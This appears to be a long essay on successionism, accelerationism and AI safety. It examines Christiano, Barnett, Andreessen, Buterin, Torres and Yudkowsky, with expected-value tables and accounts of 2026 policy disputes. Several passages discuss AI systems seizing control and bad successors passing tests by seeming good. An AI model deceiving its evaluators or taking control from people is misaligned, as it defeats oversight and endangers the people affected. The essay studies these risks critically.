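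Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, makes an academic case for a similar kinship. He starts from the idea of a collective afterlife, in which lives like ours continue after we die. People plant trees and work on cures that they won't live to see, and much of this would seem pointless if everyone were going to die soon after them. Danaher argues that artificial offspring could provide this afterlife and so make our lives more meaningful. This helps Shiller, because it suggests that the last human generation need not despair. But Danaher's argument is for creating such offspring, and people can normally have children without disappearing to make room for them.

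The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Hanson's view in his essays on otherness and control. He takes the charge of prejudice seriously and wants people to approach minds unlike their own gently. But he also recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent summers living among Alaska's grizzly bears and thought of them as friends. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him. Treadwell was right that the bears deserved respect, but this did not make them safe.

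Carlsmith's main reply is that people who fear AI are afraid it will kill them or take what is theirs, not objecting to its strangeness as such. They would object to the same conduct from other humans, and running from an armed burglar is not prejudice. Hanson's comparison of AIs with descendants leaves out this threat, because even grandchildren with appalling opinions do not usually kill their grandparents to take their property.

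Carlsmith also concedes a good deal to Hanson. AI safety advocates often argue that values are fragile, so an AI whose goals differed slightly from ours might create a future we would find worthless. Carlsmith points out that this should make us worry about other people as well, since no two humans have exactly the same values, and any of them might do terrible things with unlimited power. If a small difference is enough to ruin the future, we can't trust our neighbors or descendants with it either. Otherwise, we might live well alongside some AI systems whose values differ from ours. Carlsmith would rather we treat those who disagree with us decently, including AI, than fight to make one set of values win. This seems right, but it requires AI systems to treat us decently too, and we can't assume they will just because they came from us.

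### Uncertainty about which AI would be good

In 2018, Paul Christiano, who has worked for many years on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, asked which unaligned AI systems we should be happy to see flourish. He defined a good successor as an AI he would rather give control of the world than take a bet with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. The test is demanding because, if we value the aligned future at 1 and extinction at 0, the successor's future must be worth more than 0.9.

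Christiano did not think that the average unaligned AI would come close to passing it. Pressed for a number, he guessed that unaligned AI pursuing its own ends would recover about a quarter of the value that we lose by failing at alignment, though he said that with more thought the figure might fall to zero or rise above 90 percent. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, quotes his answer to people who picture AI as humanity's children. Christiano said it was equally accurate to compare AI with the corporations we create, and to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximizing profit. His point was that both comparisons are crude.

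Christiano also distinguished whether an AI can suffer, in which case we should treat it well, from whether what it wants would make the universe better. Compassionate people may confuse the two. A conscious AI, like a human prisoner, might deserve kindness and still have awful plans. He worried that companies would soon be able to design systems to win our sympathy. We might then hand the future to the most appealing AI instead of the best one, and anyone who objected would seem cruel.

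To show that at least some unaligned AI would be good, he described a scheme he called insane. A civilization simulates a planet, lets intelligent life evolve there, and puts the inhabitants in charge of the real world. If every civilization did this, they would in effect exchange homes, which seems better than running a 10 percent risk of extinction. Selfish civilizations would cheat by keeping their own planet and accepting another. So each civilization would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to a third group, and let out only those who would. A reader objected that predicting how aliens will behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. Even if the scheme worked, it would show only that creatures with a history like ours could be good successors, and training a chatbot is very different from evolving such creatures.

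Christiano concluded that we should still try to build aligned AI, because that would let us decide later. People who keep control can still choose to let AI inherit the universe if they come to believe it should, but nobody can reverse the decision if an unaligned AI takes control and turns out to be bad. A purely illustrative example shows how much the chance to wait might be worth. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a good successor 10 and a bad successor 0, and there is a 10 percent chance that the successor is good.

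| Choice | Value if the successor is good (10%) | Value if it is bad (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the human future | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Replace humanity now | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Find out first, and replace only if it is good | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |

On these numbers, replacing humanity now is no better than keeping it, even though a good successor would be worth ten times as much. Waiting to find out whether a successor would be good is nearly twice as good as either option. A successionist who accepts the numbers should therefore want to wait, and should agree with AI safety advocates about what to do next.

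The example assumes that we can tell whether a successor is good. If a test passes nine out of ten good successors, but also half of the bad ones because they are skilled at seeming good, the value of waiting falls from 1.9 to 1.36. If every bad successor passes, it falls to 0.91, which is less than we would get by keeping the human future and skipping the test. Christiano's worry about charming machines therefore applies to waiting, the most valuable option in the table.

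It also assumes that we can measure human and AI futures on one scale, and that a bad successor is merely worthless. If a bad successor filled the universe with suffering and was worth −10, replacing humanity now would be worth −8. The value assigned to a good successor matters even more. If Faggella is right about how much is possible, he might put it at a million instead of ten. Replacing humanity now would then be worth 100,000, and finding out first would be worth 100,000.9. Waiting would be better only if it added less than about a one in 110,000 chance of losing everything. With numbers like these, the human future hardly affects the result, and a small risk from delay would justify giving it up.

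One good reason not to decide by expected value alone is that the table leaves out the rights of people now alive and whether they agreed to be replaced. Its values would be the same even if the replacement were a massacre. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs. Someone who holds that view can also object to replacing humanity, however valuable the successor is estimated to be.

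### Sharing the future, and being replaced by force

Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, doubts that waiting is worthwhile. He argues that utilitarians who care about the total well-being in the universe, whoever has it, have no particular reason to prefer human goals to an AI's, as long as the AI is conscious and gets what it wants. Wanting a luxury watch, for example, is not obviously nobler than wanting a paperclip. Barnett also thinks that conscious AI is fairly likely. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may also arise in sophisticated machines.

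He adds that AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, so even unaligned ones will probably have recognizable concerns. He also does not think humans are very good utilitarians, because most people want comfort for themselves and their families, and when they create other conscious beings in large numbers, it is usually for food. He concludes that alignment might do good or harm on utilitarian grounds, but he doesn't rely on utilitarianism alone. He also cares about people who are alive now, and since they want to live, he agrees that alignment is valuable for them.

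Barnett rejects what he calls "human species preservationism", the view that the survival of the species matters over and above the lives of its members. He considers delaying a cure for aging by a hundred years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With a world population of eight billion, the lower risk would save 80 million people on average. But age-related causes kill roughly 40 million people a year, so about four billion would die during the delay. Only someone who cares a great deal about later generations would accept the trade, and Barnett thinks that insisting on *human* generations is speciesist.

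The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the numbers chosen for the example. If a five-year delay lowered the risk by ten percentage points, it would lose about 200 million lives and save 800 million on average, so people who care only about those now alive should want it. Barnett would reply that such large reductions are unrealistic. Arguments against speciesism cannot resolve that disagreement, which is about how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would help.

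Barnett expects AI systems to share the future with us rather than seize it. He imagines them gaining legal rights, taking jobs and trading with people, since both sides can benefit from trade. He compares them to genetically engineered humans, who might become much cleverer than the rest of us but would have little reason to overthrow the government. This is much more humane than replacement, and it would satisfy many of the people who object to Sutton. But gains from trade don't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Horses were still useful after the tractor arrived, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. People own property and can vote, so they might do better than horses if AI systems kept respecting those rights after becoming far more powerful.

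In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander imagines AIs and cyborgs settling the galaxy and sets conditions for accepting AI as a successor. He wants the successors to be conscious, and he would be more willing to accept them if they were distinct individuals. He is not sure whether a million copies of one model would be a society or a single mind. He also hopes they will care about art, science and philosophy. Even a machine whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics, because physics is useful, but music may have arisen by accident from the way human brains work, and an AI optimized for a narrow goal might have no use for it.

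Even an AI that met all these conditions would leave Alexander uneasy. He imagines scientists discovering an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they probably have hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want to stop them if we found a way. He doesn't think resisting would be prejudice, any more than it would have been racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists who wanted to wipe them out. He argues that everyone has rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who would kill us for our planet are not as superior as they believe.

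This gives a firmer answer than Williams's question about sides, because an alien could accept it too. It forbids AI to replace us by force and us to enslave AI, without ranking either above the other. It does not settle what to do about a voluntary replacement, in which people have fewer children each decade and leave more of the world to machines they like. Shiller would welcome that future. A humanist might find it very sad, but to prevent it would have to persuade people to want something else.

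## The charge that accelerationists abandoned humanism

Many people who reject a future without humans are very fond of technology, and the AI safety advocates among them resent it when accelerationists call them Luddites. They answer that the accelerationists are the ones who deserted techno-optimism. Their argument has four steps:

1. The reason to be optimistic about technology was that it makes people's lives better.
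2. Some accelerationists accept a future without people.
3. They have therefore given up the reason and kept only the enthusiasm.
4. AI safety advocates still hold the reason, and make an exception for one technology because it might kill the people it is supposed to help.

Someone could accept the second step but deny the third by giving another reason for wanting more technology. Daniel Faggella does this when he appeals to powers that humans will never have. But most people welcomed new machines for cures and higher wages, so he can't count on their support. The second step also needs care, because people can accept a risk without accepting the outcome, as patients do when they agree to an operation that could kill them.

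### Who makes the charge

In a December 2023 post about Guillaume Verdon, Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the investor Vinod Khosla that he, Eliezer Yudkowsky and almost everyone else who worried about extinction were "radically 99th percentile pro-nuclear-power" and wanted most other technologies too. Accelerationists called such people "decels", short for decelerationists. Mowshowitz thought this was unfair, and also foolish because accelerationists would lose their natural allies and have to face ordinary voters, who are much warier of technology.

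Yudkowsky saw his disagreement with Verdon as one about values. By Mowshowitz's account, he doubted that they had much to debate, since they seemed to agree about which actions would lead to which outcomes but disagreed about whether the outcome was terrible or good. If that is right, Verdon wants something different and has not misjudged the danger. Verdon's defenders, however, say he expects markets to steer AI away from killing people, which Yudkowsky does not expect. One reader remarked that a debate would have been valuable even if it only established that they agreed about outcomes. After Verdon debated another safety advocate, Connor Leahy, Mowshowitz still wished that Verdon would "fully own or disown each of his positions".

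Mowshowitz applied the charge to only some people in e/acc. He mentioned unnamed surveys in which perhaps 15 percent of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the position he attributed to Verdon. He believed most of the others wanted humans to survive and had not thought the matter through.

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) places Max Tegmark among the "doomers" because he organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. Yet at the end of *Life 3.0* he had recommended "mindful optimism", the expectation that things will go well for people who plan carefully and work hard, rather than regardless of what they do. In his view, a pause can be part of that planning.

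Religious and conservative writers make a version of the charge that most safety advocates could not use. Science and Culture Today, whose publisher promotes intelligent design, traces accelerationism to the denial that humans are exceptional. It suggests that a wish for machines to succeed us may follow inevitably from eliminative materialism, the view that beliefs and feelings as we ordinarily understand them do not exist. Many safety advocates also think that minds are purely physical, though few of them doubt that people have feelings. If materialism alone led people to give up on humanity, these advocates should have given up on it too.

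### Buterin's fork in the road

Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has worked out the fourth step in the most detail. In late November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. He explained the three drawings at the start of the essay in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

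In the accelerationist's drawing, a bear chases a boy along a single road to a bright castle, and he dies if he slows down. In the pessimist's drawing, the single road leads to a dark castle, and the bright one is already behind him. Buterin's own drawing has both the bear and a fork in the road, so the boy can die either by standing still or by taking the wrong road.

He began with the benefits of technology, saying that life in Germany was much better in 1955 than in 1930, despite everything that happened in between. He pointed out that people are more optimistic about technology in countries where incomes have grown by 6 percent a year, because they remember life without it. He treated AI as an exception because, although it might turn out well like the printing press, which also frightened people, it might instead be a much rarer kind of event, in which a more capable species replaces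 a less capable one. He put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at about 10 percent in 2023 and at 8 or 9 percent a year later.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. Buterin explained this by saying that he took seriously both the fear that AI would kill everyone and the fear that people would try to prevent this by creating an organization so powerful that nobody could ever escape it. He called his alternative d/acc, in which the *d* stands for defensive, decentralized and democratic, among other things. It involves speeding up technologies, such as better defenses against epidemics and hackers, that protect people without giving anyone control over them.

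His later statements put more weight on slowing down. "We can't just accelerate the good, we also have to slow down the bad," he wrote in January 2025, according to Bitcoinist, adding that this would require regulations that upset powerful people. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposed making those who build or use AI liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he wanted a "soft pause" button on industrial-scale hardware, which would let the world cut its computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two. In March 2026, Buterin debated Verdon on a podcast run by Andreessen's firm. Coinlive reports that he did not oppose general AI as such, but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four.

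Buterin is optimistic about the future of people, though not necessarily as they are now. ForkLog reports that in his 2023 essay he called a superintelligent AI that keeps obeying biological humans "an incredibly unstable balance". Unchained notes that he counts links between brains and computers among the defensive technologies, and he hopes that people may be able to merge with AI. Sam Altman had the same hope in 2017, but Wiblin suspected it was a vain one. If Wiblin is right, and obedient superintelligence is as unstable as Buterin thinks, a good future for people may be very hard to reach.

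### Was techno-optimism ever only about people?

The argument first claims that techno-optimism used to be humanist, which is true of most of what techno-optimists have told the public. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics blogger Noah Smith separates the belief that progress will continue from the belief that it will be good, and explains the second by saying that technology usually makes life better for most people. Big Think's *Chapter 3, Ode to Man* goes further and defends progress with Hamlet's speech about man as "the paragon of animals". It describes anti-humanists as people who call humanity a cancer, who said "we're the virus" during the covid pandemic, or who wonder whether our extinction would be a tragedy. Techno-optimists like these see humanism as a reason to want more technology, and they expect opposition from environmentalists rather than engineers.

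But some people have loved machines for other reasons. The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded the Futurist movement in 1909, thought a racing car more beautiful than a Greek statue and praised war as the world's hygiene. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined that scientists might exchange their bodies for machines and keep the rest of humanity in something like a well-run zoo. Hans Moravec's idea of machines as humanity's children belongs to this older tradition. A successionist can therefore say that he never accepted the humanist tradition and is continuing this one.

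Critics on the left doubt that techno-optimists ever had all of humanity in mind. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) asks "growth and tech for whom?" and reports that between 2009 and 2019 the richest tenth of the world's people received 24 percent of the growth in personal income, while the poorest tenth received 0.07 percent. Income figures don't include other gains, such as the fall of more than half in deaths of young children since 1990, mostly in poor countries. The question is still fair, and it also applies to safety advocates if they claim that, before AI, technology was already serving humanity well.

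In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen warned against equating technological progress with human progress, but he was also uneasy about attempts to slow technology down. Someone who distinguishes between the two kinds of progress can consistently celebrate vaccines and worry about nerve gas.

The history supports a weaker first step, that improving people's lives was the usual public justification for technology. That still gives safety advocates grounds for complaint. If a company wins public support, investment and favorable laws by promising cures, while its leaders privately expect machines to succeed humanity, the public has agreed to something it did not understand. The complaint does not apply to Bernal and Moravec, who were open about the futures they imagined.

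### Whom the charge fits

Critics make the charge against accelerationists as a group, but the men usually cited as examples differ in what they expect, what they would accept and what they promise.

| | Expects replacement? | Accepts it? | Promises human benefit? | Calls himself an accelerationist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | Yes, by AI or augmented humans | Yes, if people were really holding the universe back | Sometimes; he has predicted an "unalloyed good" for the world | Not on record |
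| Nick Land | Yes | Yes; he has written of a "cosmic case for human extinction" | No | Yes |
| Guillaume Verdon | In space, yes; on Earth, unclear | Disputed; he declared no allegiance to biology | Yes, especially since 2023 | Yes |
| Larry Page | By Tegmark's account, as the next step in evolution | Musk testified that he did; nobody has confirmed it | By Tegmark's account, he expected a good outcome | Not on record |
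| Marc Andreessen | No | No sign of it | Yes, constantly | Yes |

The charge fits exactly only if someone is an accelerationist who used to want technology for people's sake and now accepts their loss. Land calls himself an accelerationist and accepts the loss, but he never promised people anything, so he had nothing to abandon. The magazine The New World notes that he would firmly deny being an optimist. Verdon comes closer because of what he wrote in 2022, but his public statements then moved the opposite way, from post-humanism toward hope and prosperity.

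Sutton may fit the charge better than any of them, although he does not use the label. He gave Dwarkesh Patel a humanist reason for welcoming succession, then set it aside as "human-centric". This is very close to what safety advocates mean when they say accelerationists gave up the justification and kept the enthusiasm. He also opposes a pause, so he agrees with the accelerationists on policy.

The charge is more accurate when directed at successionists rather than at accelerationists in general. Many accelerationists are not successionists, and some successionists, such as Page, have never joined an accelerationist movement.

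### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen is the hardest case because he honors people who accept the loss of humanity but bases his arguments almost entirely on benefits to humans. He co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. On October 16, 2023, he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the firm's website. An encyclopedia entry, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, counts about 108 statements in the manifesto's 5,200 words. Many begin with "We believe".

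The evidence for associating Andreessen with accelerationism is strong. In the manifesto, he says he believes in it and defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". 404 Media reports that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and that the manifesto linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders, Based Beff Jezos and his co-author bayeslord. Forbes had not yet identified Jezos as Verdon. Both leaders appear with Land in a list of "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto. Andreessen tells his readers to study the people on this list, "and you too will become a Techno-Optimist".

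Andreessen and Land disagree on the central question of whom the "techno-capital machine" serves. Andreessen borrows the idea from Land but says that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and adds, "It serves us." In Fortune's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein* (2023), he is also confident that people will always be "masters of technology". Land sees people as only the machine's temporary host.

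Andreessen also wants many more people to exist. Jones (2023) quotes his belief that the population could "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more", about six times what it is now, and grow further as people settle other planets. He would have little reason to want this if he were content for humans to disappear. In a podcast episode about the manifesto, which his firm reposted in January 2026, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss how technology can improve the quality of life and support marginalized communities.

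The list of saints is therefore weak evidence about Andreessen's values. Nobody could agree with both the economist Ludwig von Mises, who defended markets because they make producers serve consumers, and Land, who expects markets to outgrow consumers altogether, yet the list includes both. Still, Andreessen chose to recommend Land without a warning. If a politician gave voters a reading list that included an enthusiast for human extinction, the voters could reasonably ask which of that author's ideas he liked. Andreessen may have wanted only Land's economics, but he did not say so.

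Andreessen is more open to criticism for promising, without argument, that people will always be in charge. *Current Affairs* compares the whole text to a catechism. Machines have served people until now partly because they could not do otherwise. Safety advocates worry about whether a machine more intelligent than us would also serve us, and the record of tractors and telephones cannot settle that. Andreessen offers no other answer. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* reports that he includes "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he calls enemies, and his list also includes "risk management". He may sincerely want people to stay in charge, but they have reason to worry if he regards efforts to manage the risks as an enemy.

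He also writes, "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us." He means that people should be proud of having mastered nature. But if mastery entitles us to rule, a more capable AI would have a better claim. Bernard Williams's defense of loyalty to human beings avoids this problem because it does not depend on our being the strongest.

Andreessen has not abandoned the human purpose of techno-optimism. He repeats it on almost every page but refuses to consider how it might fail. If AI went badly, his good intentions would make little difference to the victims, but carelessness is a different fault from indifference and calls for a different response. One can show a careless person evidence that people are in danger, whereas someone who does not mind their disappearance may already accept that evidence.

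### Lives lost to delay

The accelerationists' best reply is itself humanist. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". The first claim is plausible. European regulators gave a favorable opinion of the malaria vaccine RTS,S in 2015, but the World Health Organization asked for further trials and did not recommend wide use until 2021. Malaria kills roughly half a million people a year, mostly young children in Africa. The vaccine only partly protects them, but it would have saved many during those six years.

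Matthew Barnett's comparison between the lives a delay would cost and the lives it might save can be turned into a general rule. Suppose that AI would prevent *D* deaths a year, that *N* people are alive, and that a delay of *t* years lowers the chance of extinction by *p*. The delay costs *tD* lives and saves *pN* on average, so it is worthwhile when

*p* > *tD*/*N*

About 60 million people die each year, out of about eight billion alive. If AI prevented every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If it prevented a tenth of them, 0.075 points would be enough. Waiting eight years instead of four, as Buterin prefers, would require a reduction of 3 points in the first case and 0.3 in the second. In 2024 he put the total risk at 8 or 9 percent, so either reduction is possible, though nobody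 knows how much safer four more years would make us.

This calculation counts only people now alive, which favors the accelerationists. It also assumes that companies would use a delay to make AI safer. If they spent four extra years building larger computers and learned nothing about safety, the delay would cause deaths without preventing any. An accelerationist who thinks the risk of extinction is one in a million should oppose any delay on these grounds, which are humanist.

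Calling a delay murder is harder to defend. We don't usually call a regulator a murderer for asking for another trial, even when the drug turns out to be safe. And if slowing down a technology that would have saved people is murder, so is speeding up one that kills them. Andreessen can reject that conclusion only by claiming that AI will not kill people, and he has not argued for that claim.

### The danger of concentrated control

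Accelerationists also say that safety measures would put too much power in too few hands. According to Xataka, they accuse those who fear AI of promoting regulations that only large companies can afford to follow. eNCA reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, makes this case for small companies in particular. A worse outcome would be a world government that uses AI to watch everyone forever. People who want to prevent this are defending human freedom, and safety advocates who dismiss them as indifferent to humanity misunderstand them.

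Buterin shares the fear but doubts that free competition would keep power spread out. Some markets are natural monopolies, and he thinks AI may become one. He told 80,000 Hours that a great deal depends on how fast AI systems grow. If every company's AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a company that starts 11 percent ahead stays 11 percent ahead. But an AI that helps to improve itself might grow faster as it becomes more capable. In the simplest model of this, the growth rate rises in proportion to the AI's capability:

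d*x*/d*t* = *x*²

Suppose the leader starts with a capability of 1 and its rival with 0.9. When the leader reaches 10, its rival is at about 4.7, so the leader is about twice as capable. When the leader reaches 100, its rival is at only about 8.3, and the leader is twelve times as capable. Real companies copy one another and run short of chips and electricity, so the gap might never grow this large. But the model shows how a close race could end with one winner even if no government interfered.

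Both sides therefore have a reason to fear concentrated power, but they differ over where it would come from. Buterin's proposals try to deal with both sources. They are somewhat awkward, because a button that can switch off most of the world's computers gives a lot of power to whoever decides when to press it.

### Guilt by association

Accelerationists complain that critics judge all of them by a few alarming sentences. The writer Mike Solana said e/acc was not even a movement, only a funny and "technologically progressive meme". Mowshowitz replied that a meme does not come with several manifestos and demands that people declare which side they are on. Both had a point, because e/acc had leaders and texts, but thousands of people put "e/acc" in their profiles without reading those texts.

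One defender of Verdon said that e/acc trusts markets to keep AI friendly, and called it a philosophy of "alignment by default". He was angry that critics took a lack of allegiance to biology as approval of killing everyone. His objection seems right about many supporters. Admirers of Andreessen are not responsible for "Meltdown", nor are engineers who repost Verdon responsible for his views on posthumans.

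Association can still matter when people adopt an idea along with its source. Land trusted the techno-capital process because he did not care where it would leave people. Andreessen trusts the same process but does care about people, so he needs some reason to think it will go on serving them, and Land's work does not provide one.

### The same risk with different hopes

Suppose two laboratories each run a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. The head of one hopes for a long human future, and the head of the other would be content with a future of machines. The deaths would be the same in either case, so a government deciding whether to allow the work should treat the two risks alike and would not need to ask what either head hoped for.

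This limits what the counter-charge can achieve. Critics call Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a hypocrite for warning about AI while his company builds some of the most advanced systems. He says as clearly as anyone that AI should benefit people. If he is running as large a risk as a successionist would, his humanism does not protect the public from it today.

Wanting humans to survive may protect them later, because hopes affect how people respond to bad news. A reader of Mowshowitz's post about Verdon endorsed, with caveats, a long statement that AI built in almost any way would care about other minds and treat humans kindly. The statement ended with a promise to "back off" if he became convinced that this was false. A person who would be content with only machines surviving could not make that promise, since evidence that humans will die gives him no reason to stop. If two laboratories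 run the same risk now and new evidence raises it to 50 percent, only the one that wants humans to survive would want to quit.

Hopes also influence choices that outsiders never see. An engineer who shared Sutton's distaste for an off button might leave it out, or put less effort into making sure it worked. So it is reasonable to ask the people who run AI laboratories what they hope for, as long as a good answer isn't accepted in place of safety measures.

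Xataka compares AI to a car speeding toward a bend in the fog. One passenger has studied the map and says there is a cliff. Another believes him and pays for brakes. The third, an accelerationist, thinks the cliff is made up and fears that a Chinese car will overtake them. None of the three wants to go over the edge. A successionist would be a fourth passenger, who believed in the cliff and did not mind it as long as the car kept going. The counter-charge of abandoning humanism is true of the successionist, but safety advocates often direct it at the accelerationist.

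### The slowdown dispute of 2026

The quarrel became much more public in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), his claims prompted Amodei and other heads of AI companies to call for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, became one of the leading opponents of a slowdown.

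In 2023 accelerationists accused safety advocates of losing their nerve. In 2026, eNCA reports, they were fighting a well-financed doomsday "cult" and accusing it of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. This newer charge is about greed and fanaticism, and it doesn't depend on the two sides having once shared a belief in techno-optimism. It fits Coxon poorly, since he gave up his job at one of those companies. It is stronger against Anthropic, which could afford to follow rules that might hurt its competitors. But accelerationists also have money at stake. Xataka reports that a political fund backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised more than $75 million to oppose AI regulation, while Anthropic had given $20 million to the other side.

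Both sides mostly appealed to AI's effects on human lives. TPR describes effective accelerationists as expecting medical advances, higher living standards and an end to dangerous work. Coxon accused the companies of recklessness, which is different from wanting a successor to humanity. The strict counter-charge that accelerationists no longer care whether people survive applied to very little of what they said publicly that month. Alexandr Wang's warning against a "handover" of society to AI came closer to that charge.

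Some of the arguments had moved away from humanism in another way, by focusing on one country's advantage. TPR distinguishes effective accelerationists from the "tech right", which wants American dominance in AI and fears that regulation would let China overtake the United States. A humanist might support that if he thought an American lead would be better for everyone. But people who want one country to win are not necessarily thinking of humanity, and the counter-charge leaves them out because it covers only people who prefer machines.

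Rao (2026) defended a slower pace on accelerationist grounds in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Even someone who cares only about reaching superintelligence soon has a reason to consider slowing down, because a serious disaster could lead to a ban much longer than a pause. Safety advocates could work with such a person on the next few years without agreeing about whether the future should have people in it.

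## Whether AI safety advocates are humanists themselves

Some of the best-known AI safety advocates also look forward to a future without people as we know them. Émile Torres argues that they are therefore in no position to accuse anyone of abandoning humanity. In Torres's view, they share the accelerationists' wish for posthuman successors and only worry about getting the wrong ones.

### Team Human and Team Posthuman

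In *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* (Truthdig, 2024), Torres argues that a promise to prevent human extinction may mean much less than the public assumes. Most people take "humanity" to mean our species, *Homo sapiens*. According to Torres, transhumanists and longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future, also count posthuman descendants as long as they have capacities such as consciousness. On that definition, our species could die out without "human extinction" having happened.

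Torres borrows the name "Team Human" from the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff and sets a strict test for membership. A real humanist must reject any future in which posthumans replace our species or push it aside in the coming centuries or millennia. Elon Musk counted himself among the humanists in 2023, when he wrote that "the real battle is between the extinctionists and the humanists". Torres says Musk fails the test because his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aims to merge human brains with AI, which Torres considers extinctionism in an "obvious and undeniable sense". It is not that obvious, because the first people to receive Neuralink's implants were paralyzed, use them to control computers, and are as human as they were before. Torres has a better case against the company's long-term aim.

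A later essay, Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a halt to superintelligence. In the academic terms Torres uses, terminal extinction means that our species dies out, and final extinction means that it does so without leaving posthuman descendants. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about the second. Torres concludes that our species will disappear whether or not anyone can control superintelligence, because an uncontrolled one will kill us and a controlled one will bring about a posthuman utopia in which we have no role.

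Two histories can end the same way for the species but differ for the people in them. Suppose that no *Homo sapiens* is left in the year 3000. In one history, a machine kills eight billion people in 2030. In the other, those same people live long lives and have children, and their descendants gradually alter themselves until a biologist would classify them as a different species. Both count as terminal extinction, but hardly anyone alive today would be indifferent between them.

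### Checking the quotations

Torres relies heavily on quotations, some of which are stronger evidence than others. The 2024 essay presents "the natural and desirable next step" as Larry Page's own argument, but the phrase is Max Tegmark's summary of what Page said at a party. It also quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller accurately on engineering our extinction, but leaves out that he wanted this to happen without force.

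Yudkowsky is openly a transhumanist. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), published on his own website, he asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether a transhuman would need artificial danger to have fun. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares directs. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says it wants to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Torres quotes a footnote, apparently from the same document, which says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely.

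Torres accuses the two men of hiding this in their book, which tells readers that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence. Someone who had read only the book might well think they want superintelligence never to exist. But their own institute publishes their view, so it doesn't seem to be a secret.

Some of Yudkowsky's spoken remarks are more damaging. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, a conversation of more than four hours, he told Wolfram, a computer scientist, that he was not concerned about "being replaced by a better organism", only about the organism not being better. One sentence from such a long conversation could mislead, but this one fits what he has said elsewhere.

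Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park, and calls the suggestion callous. The words seem to come from a question-and-answer session with the podcast *Bankless*, in which the speakers were discussing what a distant future would look like if humanity survived. Yudkowsky had just described the happy future as "beings of light" having fun in a computing fabric powered by the Sun, which is certainly posthuman. But he begins the sentence about clearing the Earth with "Maybe there's enough real sentiment in people", so he is probably imagining people who care enough about the Earth to move off it and preserve it, not people being killed.

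The strongest evidence for Torres's view comes from Yudkowsky's conversation with Daniel Faggella. Yudkowsky said that if sacrificing every human being were the only reliable way to get godlike superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, he "would ultimately make that trade-off", but he added that this is not the choice we face. Torres first quotes these conditions, then drops them a few paragraphs later and says that Yudkowsky would "even sacrifice" all of humanity for utopia. Even with the conditions, Yudkowsky is saying that a world of good enough AI minds could be worth the loss of every human being. This is experiential successionism about a hypothetical case, and Faggella would largely agree with it.

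The other people Torres cites hold milder views. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve our being "transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". He is describing humans changing rather than being replaced. Ord also wants a long period of reflection before humanity makes choices it can't reverse. But he doesn't tie the value of the future to human bodies. The Atlantic quotes his hope that we will fill other worlds with "life and love and thought", which posthumans could also do.

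Nick Bostrom's work gives Torres better support. One of the four types of existential risk in his 2002 paper, the "crunch", includes futures in which human life continues but people have permanently lost the chance to become posthuman. Torres would call some of those futures a success, while Bostrom treats them as catastrophes, so the two disagree about more than the meaning of a word.

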